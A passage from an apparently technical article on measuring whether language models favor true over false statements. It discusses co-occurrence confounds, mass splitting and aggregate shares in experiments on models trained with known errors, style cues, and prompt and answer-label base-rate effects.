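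The 20 models tested had 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. The best, Falcon 40B Instruct, scored 0.80, while people averaged 0.95. The models did best on social interactions, averaging 0.86, and worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62. Changing only the names and objects moved the scores of two small models by as much as 0.07, so differences of a few hundredths between models may mean little.

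The design stops a model from scoring well simply by favoring common targets. Ivanova and colleagues also checked whether accuracy still varied with two surface features, the number of words in an item and their average frequency. Models did worse on longer items. Unexpectedly, they also did worse on items whose words were more common on average, because the two hardest domains, physical and spatial relations, use very common words.

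The result for word frequency reversed in a regression that included the domain, the type of item and both surface features. The coefficients were +0.07 for word frequency and −0.04 for the number of words, both statistically significant. Each is the change in the log odds of a right answer per standard deviation of the feature. For a model that is right 75% of the time, an increase of one standard deviation would raise accuracy to about 76.3% for word frequency and lower it to about 74.2% for the number of words. These effects are small, and differences between domains remained after controlling for them.

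The researchers also built a baseline from word2vec, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The baseline chose the context whose words were most similar to the target's, ignoring word order. It scored only 0.39, probably because many pairs of contexts contain the same words in a different order, so it rates them as equally similar. But the language models, unlike people, tended to do better on the kinds of items where this baseline did better. Associations between words therefore seem to have helped the models even in a carefully crossed test.

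### What survives: words that occur together

Crossing removes the separate effects of subject and answer but keeps every effect specific to their combination. A combination can be likely because it is true, but also because the subject and the answer often occur together in text. A model that had learned only that "Lomé" often appears near "Togo", and "Lyon" near "France", would pass the crossed test without having learned what "is in" means.

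Often these associations agree with the facts, but sometimes they don't. Text about Australia mentions Sydney far more than Canberra, so a model that relies on association will prefer the false statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to the true one. Crossing countries with their capitals can't detect this problem, because Sydney isn't the capital of any country and so can't be included. The model would pass a test that crosses Australia and France with Canberra and Paris, and still name Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia.

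The project page of *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a model names Toronto instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada. Kang and Choi tried to reduce this bias by training models further on data chosen to counteract it. The models memorized the rare facts in that data but were no better at recalling other rare facts.

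*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) distinguishes two shortcuts. A model can rely on how often an answer occurs with the wording of the relation, so that it tends to give the same answer for every subject. It can also rely on how often the answer occurs with the subject, ignoring the relation the sentence states between them. Crossing subjects exposes the first shortcut but not the second.

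To expose the second, we can keep the subject and cross the relation. Sydney isn't Australia's capital, but it is its largest city. Suppose a model gives these log-probabilities:

| Statement begins | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| The largest city in Australia is | −4.0 | −0.4 |

The model gives the wrong capital, but the double difference is (−1.5 − 0.4) − (−1.2 − 4.0) = 3.3. Both columns involve Australia, so Australia's stronger association with Sydney cancels. The model has therefore learned a link between Canberra and being a capital, even though the association with Sydney outweighs it. That link could still be between the words "capital" and "Canberra", with no reference to Australia.

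Crossing subjects, relations and answers would also remove this link. For example, one person might have been born in Paris and died in London, and another born in London and died in Paris. Combining each person with each relation and each city gives eight statements, four of them true. Each person appears with each city equally often in true and false statements, and so does each relation. Subtracting the sum for the false statements from the sum for the true ones therefore cancels all the two-way associations. Few facts fit this pattern, so it works better as a check on a small set than as a general method.

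A model may also be able to do more reasoning with a fact than with a word association. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) reports that models tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts that connect them. Co-occurrence statistics were encoded in the middle layers and were of little use for reasoning beyond simple questions, while factual associations were in the lower layers and supported many kinds of reasoning. If so, it would be useful for a test of capitals to include questions that require a further step, such as which city most foreign ambassadors to Australia work in.

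### Setting truth against association

When crossing isn't possible, we can reverse the association in half the pairs, as Namjoo and colleagues reversed clues in wording. The true answer should occur with the subject more often than the false answer in the first half of the pairs, and less often in the second. A model that scores 95% on the first half and 60% on the second relies on both truth and association.

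*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) similarly splits a test in which a model decides whether a second statement follows from a premise. For example, "George Bush was the governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The researchers replaced the premises with random ones, so that the right answer was always no. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were each about twice as likely to answer yes when they rated the second statement true on its own.

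Word frequency had a smaller effect. The models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to accept a false inference when the main expression in the second statement was more common than the one in the premise. The models seemed excellent at reasoning on items where the right answer agreed with these tendencies, but some did hardly better than guessing when it went against what they already treated as true. These models date from 2022 and 2023, but the design works for any model.

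Regression on corpus counts uses all the pairs and doesn't require splitting them in half. Let d be the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. For each pair, we also count how often each answer appears with the subject (c) and how often it appears at all (f), and fit

d = b₀ + b₁ × log(c_true / c_false) + b₂ × log(f_true / f_false) + error

When the counts are equal, both logarithms are zero, so b₀ estimates the preference for truth that the counts don't explain. Suppose b₀ is 0.8, b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is 0.2. If Sydney occurs with Australia four times as often as Canberra does, and is five times as common overall, the predicted d is 0.8 − 0.69 − 0.32 = −0.21. The model would therefore favor Sydney, though it would favor Canberra if the counts were equal.

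This estimate can be too low as well as too high. A model learns that Lomé is in Togo from sentences that mention both, and those sentences also raise their co-occurrence count. Controlling for co-occurrence therefore removes part of what the model learned from true statements, along with associations unrelated to truth. Counting sentences that state the fact separately from other sentences would help, but is much harder.

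Researchers usually take the counts from a substitute for the training data. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia to study questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured a model's confidence by the average probability of the tokens in its answer. They then calculated the partial correlation between confidence and the number of articles mentioning both subject and answer, controlling for the popularity of each. Among wrong answers, this correlation ranged across six models from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. It was close to zero for birthplaces, where few articles mention both the player and the city. The correlation was no weaker in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than in a 7-billion-parameter one.

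The study's summary describes wrong answers as more popular than the right ones or more closely associated with the subject, but their popularity varied by topic. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were mostly the same well-known cities, with pages in a median of 186 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 75 for the true birthplaces. Its wrong film directors were typically obscure, with pages in a median of 5 editions, compared with 21 for the true directors.

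Researchers can also estimate counts from the model itself when its training data are secret. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) did this using features of how a model computes an answer from a subject. The method was much better at estimating how often an answer appeared in the training data than how often it appeared with the subject. A test of truth most needs the count of subject and answer together, but the method barely beat a simple baseline at estimating it.

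### Famous subjects and familiar claims

When two statements express the same fact, a model's recognition of each can depend on which name comes first and how famous that person is. For example, "Diego Maradona has a brother named Raul Maradona" and "Raul Maradona has a brother named Diego Maradona" are equivalent. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found that models more often recognized the version that begins with the famous person. The study used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and counted how often each name appeared in an 11-terabyte collection of that data. The table shows how often the model confirmed a fact when asked a yes-or-no question.

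| Relation | Famous name first | Obscure name first | Both names famous, original order | Both names famous, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 70.9% | 45.0% | 66.6% | 67.3% |
| Sibling of | 78.6% | 67.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 17.6% | 11.0% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| Borders with | 14.7% | 14.1% | 67.4% | 67.6% |

A name counts as famous if it appears more than 100,000 times and obscure if it appears no more than 1,000 times. When one name was famous and the other obscure, the difference was statistically significant for every relation except borders. It disappeared when both names were famous. He and colleagues suggest that famous people and places usually come first in sentences, so the fact mostly appears in that order in the training data.

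The test included only true facts, and a fact counted as recognized if the model said yes to any of up to 36 versions with different names. A model that was more inclined to say yes to questions beginning with a famous name would have produced the same pattern. Adding false statements with the same names in the same positions would distinguish this bias from recognition of the facts. The result is a reason, when comparing likelihoods, to keep the order of subject and answer the same throughout a set and to cross subjects that are about equally well known.

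How often people make a claim may also affect whether a model judges it false. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false claims about the climate that three models had correctly judged false, and added expressions of uncertainty such as "may" or "it is believed". The models stopped judging the claim false in about 25% of the new versions. The researchers then asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how often people make such a statement. For each additional point, the odds that the model had not judged the statement false were 7.1% higher for GPT-4o, 2.5% higher for Llama 3 and 4.9% higher for DeepSeek-V2. A difference of ten points would roughly double the odds for GPT-4o and raise them by 28% for Llama 3.

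This link explained little of the variation in the models' judgments, and it may not be a direct effect of frequency. The frequencies were the models' own estimates, not counts. Some of the new versions were also arguably true, since adding "some people believe" to a false claim can produce a correct statement about what people believe. About half of the versions with expressions of belief were not labeled "false". If models also consider such statements common, the two ratings would be correlated even if frequency did not influence judgments of truth.

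Van de Sande and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to find a statement more credible when they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most studies of this effect don't check whether repetition raises ratings of truth in particular or ratings of any kind. The paper therefore compares truth ratings with ratings on other dimensions, and the same check would suit language models. If a model rates frequent claims as both truer and more interesting, for example, familiarity is probably raising its ratings in general.

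## Counting every possible false answer in models trained on known errors

When researchers don't know all the text a model was trained on, they can only estimate corpus counts. They can get exact counts by writing the training text themselves and training a new model on it, as Ravfogel and colleagues did to study truth directions. Krestnikov did this with solved math problems to test whether a model favors correct answers more than its training text does.

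### Why copying frequencies is enough to win

In the earlier example, half of the training sentences placed Lomé in Togo and the rest named four other countries equally often. A model that copies those frequencies gives Togo a higher probability than each wrong country, but if we sample its answers, it will be wrong half the time.

The cause is mass splitting, the division of probability among several strings on one side, which makes each of them look weak in a comparison. (In surface form competition, it is the true answer that loses probability this way, to other wordings of itself.)

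More generally, suppose a fraction p of the solutions are correct and the rest divide evenly among n errors. Each error then gets (1 − p)/n, and the correct answer beats it whenever

p > (1 − p)/n, which simplifies to p > 1/(n + 1)

With four errors, the correct answer wins every pair as long as slightly more than 20% of the solutions are correct.

The remedy is to compare the correct answer c with all the possible errors e₁ to eₙ together. The aggregate share is

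P(c) / [P(c) + P(e₁) + … + P(eₙ)]

Its null is p, the fraction of solutions in the training text that are correct, however many forms the errors take. We can also calculate a single-error share, which compares the correct answer with only one of the errors. When half of the solutions are correct, a model that copies frequencies scores as follows:

| Equally common errors | Probability of each | Pairs won | Single-error share | Aggregate share |
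|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% (ties) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 17 | 2.9% | 100% | 94% | 50% |

Krestnikov ran an experiment much like the last row, in which each problem had 17.5 possible errors on average and the model could not predict which one the corpus would use. Two models with more than 400 million parameters had single-error shares of 92.5% and 92.7%. Copying frequencies would have given about 94.1%, so these shares don't show a preference for truth, though they would seem to show an almost complete one if compared with 50%.

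Comparing the probabilities of "Togo" and "France" after "The city of Lomé is in" is enough to tell which of the two a model is more likely to write. To find out whether training filters errors out, we also have to count the other wrong countries, because the probability of a wrong answer may be split among them.

### Problems with one right and one wrong solution

Krestnikov trained models of four sizes on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so the expected score for a model with no preference for correct solutions was exactly 50%. In the version with random errors, the wrong solution contained a plausible slip at one step, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. A program generated the slips, so a second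 program could list every wrong solution the first could have written for each problem. The second program stopped with an error if the wrong solution in the corpus was not on its list.

At 86 million parameters, the model won 87.4% of pairs, and its single-error share was 77.6%. Its aggregate share was only 59.0%, so it was about 1.4 times as likely to be right as wrong.

This share is hard to interpret because the models had trained on these same problems. A model that had memorized which error each problem appeared with in training, and reproduced the training frequencies, would score 50%. If there were five possible errors, a model that had memorized only the kinds of error that occur would score about 83%. The aggregate share would be 50% in both cases.

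Smaller models did well on pairs too, but their aggregate shares were below 50%. The table also includes a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

| Parameters | Pairs won, both solutions in corpus | Aggregate share, both solutions in corpus | Aggregate share, one solution per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
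| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

The model with 26 million parameters ranked the correct solution higher in slightly more pairs than the largest model did, but gave it less than half of the probability. On the second corpus, which averaged 5.5 possible errors per problem, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters and above. Krestnikov claims the effect only at 86 million, where results from the two corpora agree.

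### Calibration on text without errors

An aggregate share of 18.6% doesn't mean that the smallest model preferred errors. It may have been unable to do the mathematics. To check this, Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions at all, where the share should be 100%. These are the results when the same models are scored against one possible error and against 18:

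| Parameters | Share against 1 error | Share against 18 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 95.1% | 64.1% |
| 12 million | 99.6% | 93.2% |
| 26 million | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| 86 million | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The smallest model's training data contained no wrong answers, but the model couldn't calculate well enough to rule them out. It gave a little probability to each of the 18 errors, which added up to 36% of the total. This share grows as we list more errors.

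A leak can only lower the aggregate share, so a share above the null is good evidence that the model prefers correct answers. A share below the null could reflect a preference for errors or just poor mathematics. We can't correct the smallest model's score by adding 36 points, because a model trained on errors may leak differently from one that wasn't.

Leaks also make the result harder to reproduce on new problems. In another experiment, Krestnikov trained models on 500,000 texts and tested them on about 2,500 problems not included in those texts. When the correct and wrong answers had the same length, the aggregate share was 45.5% at 86 million parameters and 48.5% at 202 million. Only two models clearly passed 50%, with 56.8% at 418 million parameters and 54.9% at 474 million. Both were based on Qwen3, a newer design. A model of about the same size based on the older GPT-2 design averaged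 51.2%, with one run above the null and one at it.

Even the Qwen3 result depends on using only problems whose answers have the same length. Across all problems, including those whose answers differ in length, the 474-million-parameter model's share was 49.6%.

### One consistent false rule

Errors in real text are often not random, because many people share the same misconception and make the same mistake. Krestnikov imitated this by replacing the random slips with one false rule for each type of problem. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c multiplies only the first term, so it turns 3(2x + 5) − 4x into 2x + 5. Each problem then has one correct and one false solution, so mass splitting can't occur.

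The preference for correct solutions disappeared. When the corpus contained both solutions to each problem, the aggregate share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Much of this apparent slight preference for the false rule is due to length, because the false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, which raised their total probability. On problems whose two solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. When the corpus contained one solution per problem, the share on equal-length problems was between 49.3% and 49.9%.

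In one exception, a consistent false rule did worse than the truth. This separate experiment used a different false rule, and the correct answer received more than half of the probability at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. Length can't be the reason, because the correct and false answers were almost equally long. Perhaps the correct rule was easier to learn than this false one, and this mattered less in larger models.

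When false solutions outnumber correct ones in the training data, models tend to prefer the false ones. Krestnikov varied the proportion of false solutions for models with 3.5 million parameters. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs if 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% if 80% were false. Pairs are a fair test here because there is only one false solution to compare.

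When 90% of the solutions contained random errors, the models still preferred the correct one in 59.9% of pairs. By the formula above, more than nine equally common errors are enough for the models to prefer the correct solution in every pair at that ratio. An earlier version of the paper, which gave the figure as 67%, presented it as evidence that a preference for truth persists even when errors are nine times as common. The revised version no longer presents the result as evidence of this.

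A better test of this claim gave the 86-million-parameter model one, two or four random errors for each correct solution and measured the aggregate share:

| Errors per correct solution | Null | Aggregate share | Aggregate share, equal lengths | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

The preference looks weaker as errors become more common, because the share of pairs won falls. The aggregate share shows no such weakening when it is compared with its own null, the share of correct solutions in the training text. With four errors per correct solution and equal lengths, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times those in the training text, up from 1.3 times with one error per correct solution. Each figure averages only two training runs, but this is the best evidence in the paper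 that random errors can greatly outnumber correct solutions without removing the preference.

### Two experiments that lost their original meaning

Krestnikov first explained the results by compression. A model trained to predict text is in effect learning to compress it, because predictable text takes less space to store. The correct solutions all follow from a few rules, but a model would have to store each random error separately. If models favor whatever compresses best, they should prefer correct solutions to random errors, but not to errors that follow a consistent false rule.

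Between the two extremes, each error could follow one of several false rules, picked at random for each problem. Each rule is short, but the model also has to store which rule goes with which problem. If this explanation is right, adding more rules should make the errors harder to compress and strengthen the preference for correct solutions.

The first test seemed to confirm this. With one false rule, the smallest models chose the correct solution in fewer than half of the pairs. With two false rules, they chose it in 77.6%.

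| False rules | Probability of each false answer if copied | Pairs won | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 25% | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 5% | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The aggregate share didn't change between one rule and two. The second rule only split the false answers' probability in two, which produced the jump that an earlier version of the paper called its most revealing result. With more rules the aggregate share fell, probably because of leaks, since these models have 3.5 million parameters and each added rule gives them another false answer to leak to. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now reports the experiment as a negative control, which shows how the measure behaves when the supposed effect is absent.

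The other negative control used four versions of the false system, each longer to describe than the last, starting with the single rule that was the exception above. At 86 million parameters, the single-error share rose from each version to the next, from 55.6% to 60.7%, 67.2% and 71.8%. The aggregate share went from 55.6% to 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. If models favored whatever is easiest to compress, the aggregate share should have risen too.

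A third piece of evidence came from gzip, a file-compression program. Across nine kinds of training text, models won more pairs when gzip compressed the correct solutions better than the wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.67. But four of the nine texts had several false rules, and adding rules both made the errors more varied, and so harder to compress, and raised the number of pairs won through mass splitting. When Krestnikov instead used the aggregate share for the five texts with between one and ten false rules, the correlation became −0.90, though with so few texts this could be chance.

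Mass splitting also affected a claim about model size. The earlier version reported that adding checks on the results to problems with consistent errors restored some preference for correct solutions, but less so in larger models, with 70.9% of pairs won at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million. On the main corpus, however, the difference between pairs won and aggregate share shrinks from 53 percentage points to 28 over the same range of sizes. The percentage of pairs won can therefore fall as models grow even if the underlying preference doesn't weaken, and Krestnikov no longer interprets the trend.

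The remaining evidence for the compression account is the contrast between random errors and most of the consistent ones. Compression is one possible explanation for this contrast, but the experiments don't measure compression directly.

### Errors with a learnable pattern

Random errors differ from a consistent false rule in that they take many forms and can't be predicted from the problem. Krestnikov tested the second difference with multiplication problems whose false answers were the correct answer plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In the easiest version, a single digit calculated from the problem determined which number to add. If the table gave 7 for a problem whose answer was 168, the false answer was always 175. The errors still took many forms, but a model that learned the pattern could predict each one.

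For the models with 418 and 474 million parameters, the aggregate share was above 50% when the errors were random but fell below 50% when they followed the learnable pattern. With this pattern, the share also fell below 50% for models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. When the choice of number depended on two or three digits, the pattern was harder to learn and the share rose to about 50%.

Here, the single-error share indicates how much of the pattern a model has learned. A model that copied frequencies would score 50% if it could predict the false answer exactly, and 90.9% if it could only narrow the answer to ten numbers. At 474 million parameters, the score was 65.1% with one digit, 88.6% with two and 91.6% with three. The models had therefore learned a good part of the one-digit pattern and almost none of the three-digit one.

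One reading is that the correct answer has an advantage only while the model can't predict which error to expect, because that uncertainty lowers the probability it gives to each error. Once the errors are predictable, the advantage disappears and the model gives more probability to the false answers.

The other reading is that the models were just less sure of the correct answer. The correct answer was still almost twice as likely as the error that the pattern predicted, which is odd if the models had moved their probability to that error. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 45%, the predicted error 24% and the other listed errors 31% between them. Its single-error share is 65% and its aggregate share is 45%, but much of the probability on false answers is on ones that the corpus would never give for that problem. The texts with random errors also contained different problems from the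 texts with patterned errors, so the models may have been better at one set. Krestnikov does not choose between the two readings.

### When nobody can list the false answers

Computing the aggregate share requires a complete list of false answers. For a question like which country Lomé is in, we can list every country and add up the probabilities of each country's different names, but we can't list every false explanation of why the sky is blue.

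Krestnikov encountered this problem with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One version of the corpus replaced the names, places and dates in half of the paragraphs with random others of the same type. The other version used consistent replacements, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models with 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph to the altered one in 71.4% of pairs when the replacements were random and 45.9% when they were consistent.

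The earlier version of the paper presented this as the same contrast in real text. But a paragraph with several names can be randomly altered in an enormous number of ways, so a model that copied frequencies would score nearly 100% on those pairs. The observed 71.4% is low compared with that null, and it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the small models' limited knowledge.

A follow-up used paragraphs with only one name to replace, of a type with few enough possible replacements to count them all, such as nationalities. That still left an average of 2,764 false versions of each paragraph. After training on random replacements, the 86-million-parameter model gave the original 4.0% of the total probability. A model trained on unaltered Wikipedia paragraphs, which ideally would give it 100%, gave it only 5.6%. The small probabilities of thousands of false versions added up to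 far more than the probability of the true one, so the test doesn't measure preference. With consistent replacements, each paragraph had only one false version, and the original's share averaged 52.4%, close to the null. However, only 25 of these paragraphs had true and false versions of equal length.

For models trained on ordinary web text, we don't know what fraction of the training data's statements about Lomé are correct, even with a full list of countries. The aggregate share still shows how likely the model is to name the right country, but without a known null, we can't use it to tell whether the model is more accurate than its training data.

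If a model writes its own solution, we don't need a list of false answers, but the probability of error can still be split among several of them. Krestnikov had the models solve 500 new problems, choosing the most likely token at each step. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8%, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.6%. Below that size, this is the only test that separates the two kinds of error. But a model that copies the frequencies in its training data and always writes its most likely answer would solve every problem when the errors are split four ways, and about half when there is a single false rule. We would therefore expect a gap between the two groups even without a preference for truth.

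The same caution applies to *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), which trained models on additions and replaced some answers with random numbers of the same length. The models still learned to add correctly. They did worse when trained on answers generated by an earlier version of the model, even when the proportion of wrong answers was similar. A random 19-digit number almost never occurs twice, so no single wrong answer gets much probability, whereas a model's own mistakes are likely to follow a pattern.

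### Formal style as a cue

Krestnikov gave correct and wrong solutions the same format, but in real text, true and false claims often come from different kinds of source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the style of a text affects which of two conflicting claims a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two sets of facts, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Each person had five biographies in one style with the first set of facts and five in another style with the second. They trained Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements of each version.

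| Styles compared | Facts from the first style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper / novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report / novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper / social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling / poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper / scientific report | 50.3% |

Each fact had only two versions, equally common, so mass splitting can't explain these results, and a model with no preference would score 50%. The preference for newspapers over novels ranged from 55.0% for employers to 80.1% for birth dates. It was just as strong (64.8%) when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so it didn't arise because the statements resembled newspaper text. They don't report the same check for spelling, where correctly spelled test statements could favor the versions from correctly spelled biographies. In the Pythia family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media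 grew with model size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favor a style when texts in that style tend to agree with other texts. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, biographies without a named source supported the first group's claims nine times as often as the second's. The model then also favored the first group's claims about people for whom there was no such support. When the two groups had equal support, it favored neither. The model could even learn to distinguish issues of a single newspaper by whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

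The same method removed the preference for formal style. When newspapers and novels had equal backing, the model preferred their claims about equally often, and when novels had nine times as much backing as newspapers, it preferred the novels' claims. The model therefore seems to use formal style as a sign that a claim will agree with the rest of the training text. Claims that agree with the rest of the text are often true, but these claims were about invented people and none were true, so the experiment measures only the model's reliance on style.

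These results come from further training models from 2023 and earlier on artificial biographies, so they may not describe how a model first learns from the web. They do point to a confound that matched pairs don't remove. Many of the facts researchers use in tests appear in encyclopedias and newspapers, while myths appear more often in casual writing. A model that gave more weight to claims from formal text would therefore favor true statements, even if every test statement had the same neutral wording. Researchers who write their own training text can separate truth from formality by stating half of the true claims and half of the false ones formally, and the rest casually.

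Later work has studied conflicting facts both inside a model and in its prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also trains a model further on biographies that contradict each other. It chooses facts that can be identified by their first token, so researchers can follow both versions through the network by tracking two tokens. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) puts the conflict in the prompt, where a table from a civil registry disagrees with one from a social media user. Some prompts repeat the user's table, which adds no independent evidence but can still sway the model. Telling Gemma models to consider both credibility and repetition reduced this effect but did not restore the ranking of sources they gave without the repeated table.

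## How the prompt changes the measured preference

After choosing the pairs and the scoring rule, researchers still have to decide what text surrounds the statements. Four arrangements are common:

| Method | What the model reads | What we compare |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Nothing before the statement | The log-probabilities of the two statements |
| Statement after a context | "Here is a fact from an atlas", then the statement | The same, given the context |
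| True or false | One statement, then "TRUE or FALSE?" | "TRUE" against "FALSE", for each statement |
| Forced choice | Both statements, labeled A and B, then "Which is true?" | "A" against "B" |

Scoring a statement on its own only requires the model to predict text, so it works even for small models. But the score is also affected by how common the word "France" is, and by everything else that makes a sentence likely. Text placed before the statement indicates what kind of text comes next, so after a line about an atlas, the model should assign less probability to fiction or a joke.

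When we ask the model to answer TRUE or FALSE, the statement becomes part of the input, and the model no longer has to produce a word such as "France". The score then depends on whether the model interprets the question correctly and how likely it is to output "TRUE" regardless of the statement. In a forced choice, the model can compare the two statements directly, but it may favor one answer letter or position.

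### A context can make a false statement likely

*Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* (Shi, Hauer and colleagues, 2026) measured surprisal, which is log-probability with its sign reversed. After "The capital of Malta is" alone, "Valletta" had a surprisal of 0.16 and "Brasília" 18.1. When the false sentence "The capital of Malta is Brasília" came first, the surprisal of "Valletta" rose to 2.5. When the prompt presented the false sentence as a reason ("Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore…"), it rose to 12.8. If these are natural logarithms, the probability of the true answer fell from 85% to 8%, and then to about three in a million. The four models in the study had 3 to 4 billion parameters and answered at least 88% of direct questions about capitals correctly, so not knowing the capitals doesn't explain the change.

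The probability that the true answer loses must go to other words, and some of it can go to the false statement in the prompt. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) studied this in 26 models by putting a sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and scoring the same sentence as a response. The sentence's average log-probability per token was significantly higher with that context than without it. This effect was smaller in larger models, but the context influenced their other responses more. Part of the cause is repetition, since *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that even random tokens become more likely once they have appeared in the context.

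A prompt used to test whether a model prefers true statements should be the same for both statements and mention either neither answer or both equally often. This also applies to worked examples in the prompt, since three examples with the answer "France" would make "France" more likely.

When a context precedes a sentence, the probability of the deciding word can reflect that context more reliably than the probability of the whole sentence. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, used sentences such as "The girl had a little beak", which makes sense if she has dressed up as a canary. Six models gave "beak" and its equivalents a higher probability after the helpful context than after an irrelevant one in 90% to 99% of items. They did the same for the whole sentence in 76% to 84% of items. After an unexpected word, the models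 quickly adjusted their predictions for the words that followed, which partly hid the effect of the context.

### The base rates of answer labels

When the prompt asks a multiple-choice question, the base rates of the answer labels affect the measurement instead of those of the country names. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured the base rates of the letters A to D, which label the options in the exam collection MMLU. Their control prompt had no question, used the word "choice" as the text of all four options, and ended with "the best answer choice is (". They recorded the probability of each letter, averaged over all 24 orders of the labels. They avoided an empty prompt because "A" is also a common first word.

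All five models gave A the highest base rate. The researchers then grouped the questions in each of 57 subjects by correct letter, and correlated accuracy in each group with that letter's base rate. The correlation was nearly perfect for GPT-2, Mistral and SOLAR, and not significant for Llama 2 and Llama 3. GPT-2 was right almost every time the answer was A and almost never otherwise.

One remedy is to judge every option on the same token. Each option gets its own prompt, ending with "answer choice A is the", "answer choice B is the", and so on, and its score is the probability that the next token is "best". This weakened the correlation for every model except Llama 3, and removed it for Mistral. But preferences among the letters remained. Mistral scored 10.7% on a version of the test where A was never correct, and 30% to 34% on versions where another letter was never correct. Accuracy on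 the ordinary test also fell, from 57.4% to 34.1% for Llama 3.

The letter still affects the score because it is now part of the context. The model may assign "best" a higher probability after "Answer choice A is the" than after "Answer choice C is the", whatever the options contain.

In the follow-up *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each option was the most correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes". They tried this without written reasoning, with written reasoning, and with APriCoT, in which the model reasons about each option separately before judging it.

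| Method | Variation in choices associated with base rates (r²) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 0.68 | 38.0% |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 0.93 | 35.6% |
| APriCoT | 0.35 | 42.8% |
| Correct answers, for comparison | 0.08 | – |

The researchers suggest that ordinary reasoning tends to justify an early guess, while APriCoT makes the model consider every option. But the correlations without APriCoT were the opposite of what a base-rate effect would produce, since the model mostly chose C, the letter with the lowest base rate. Subtracting the base rates, as PMI does, would have favored C even more. Each correlation also uses the same four base rates, so a high r² may show little more than a stable preference for C in every subject. Putting each answer under each letter and averaging the results is safer because it needs no estimate of the base rates.

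### A bias towards TRUE, step by step

For a single statement, let the margin be log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). Suppose it is the sum of the model's evidence for the statement, e, and a fixed bias towards TRUE of 1.5. We also ask a reversed question, "The following statement is wrong. TRUE or FALSE?", where TRUE is the right answer for false statements. The margin is then 1.5 − e. Here are invented margins for four matched pairs:

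| Pair | True statement, direct | True statement, reversed | False statement, direct | False statement, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

With the direct question, the model answers TRUE whenever the margin is above zero. It gets all four true statements right but only one of the four false ones.

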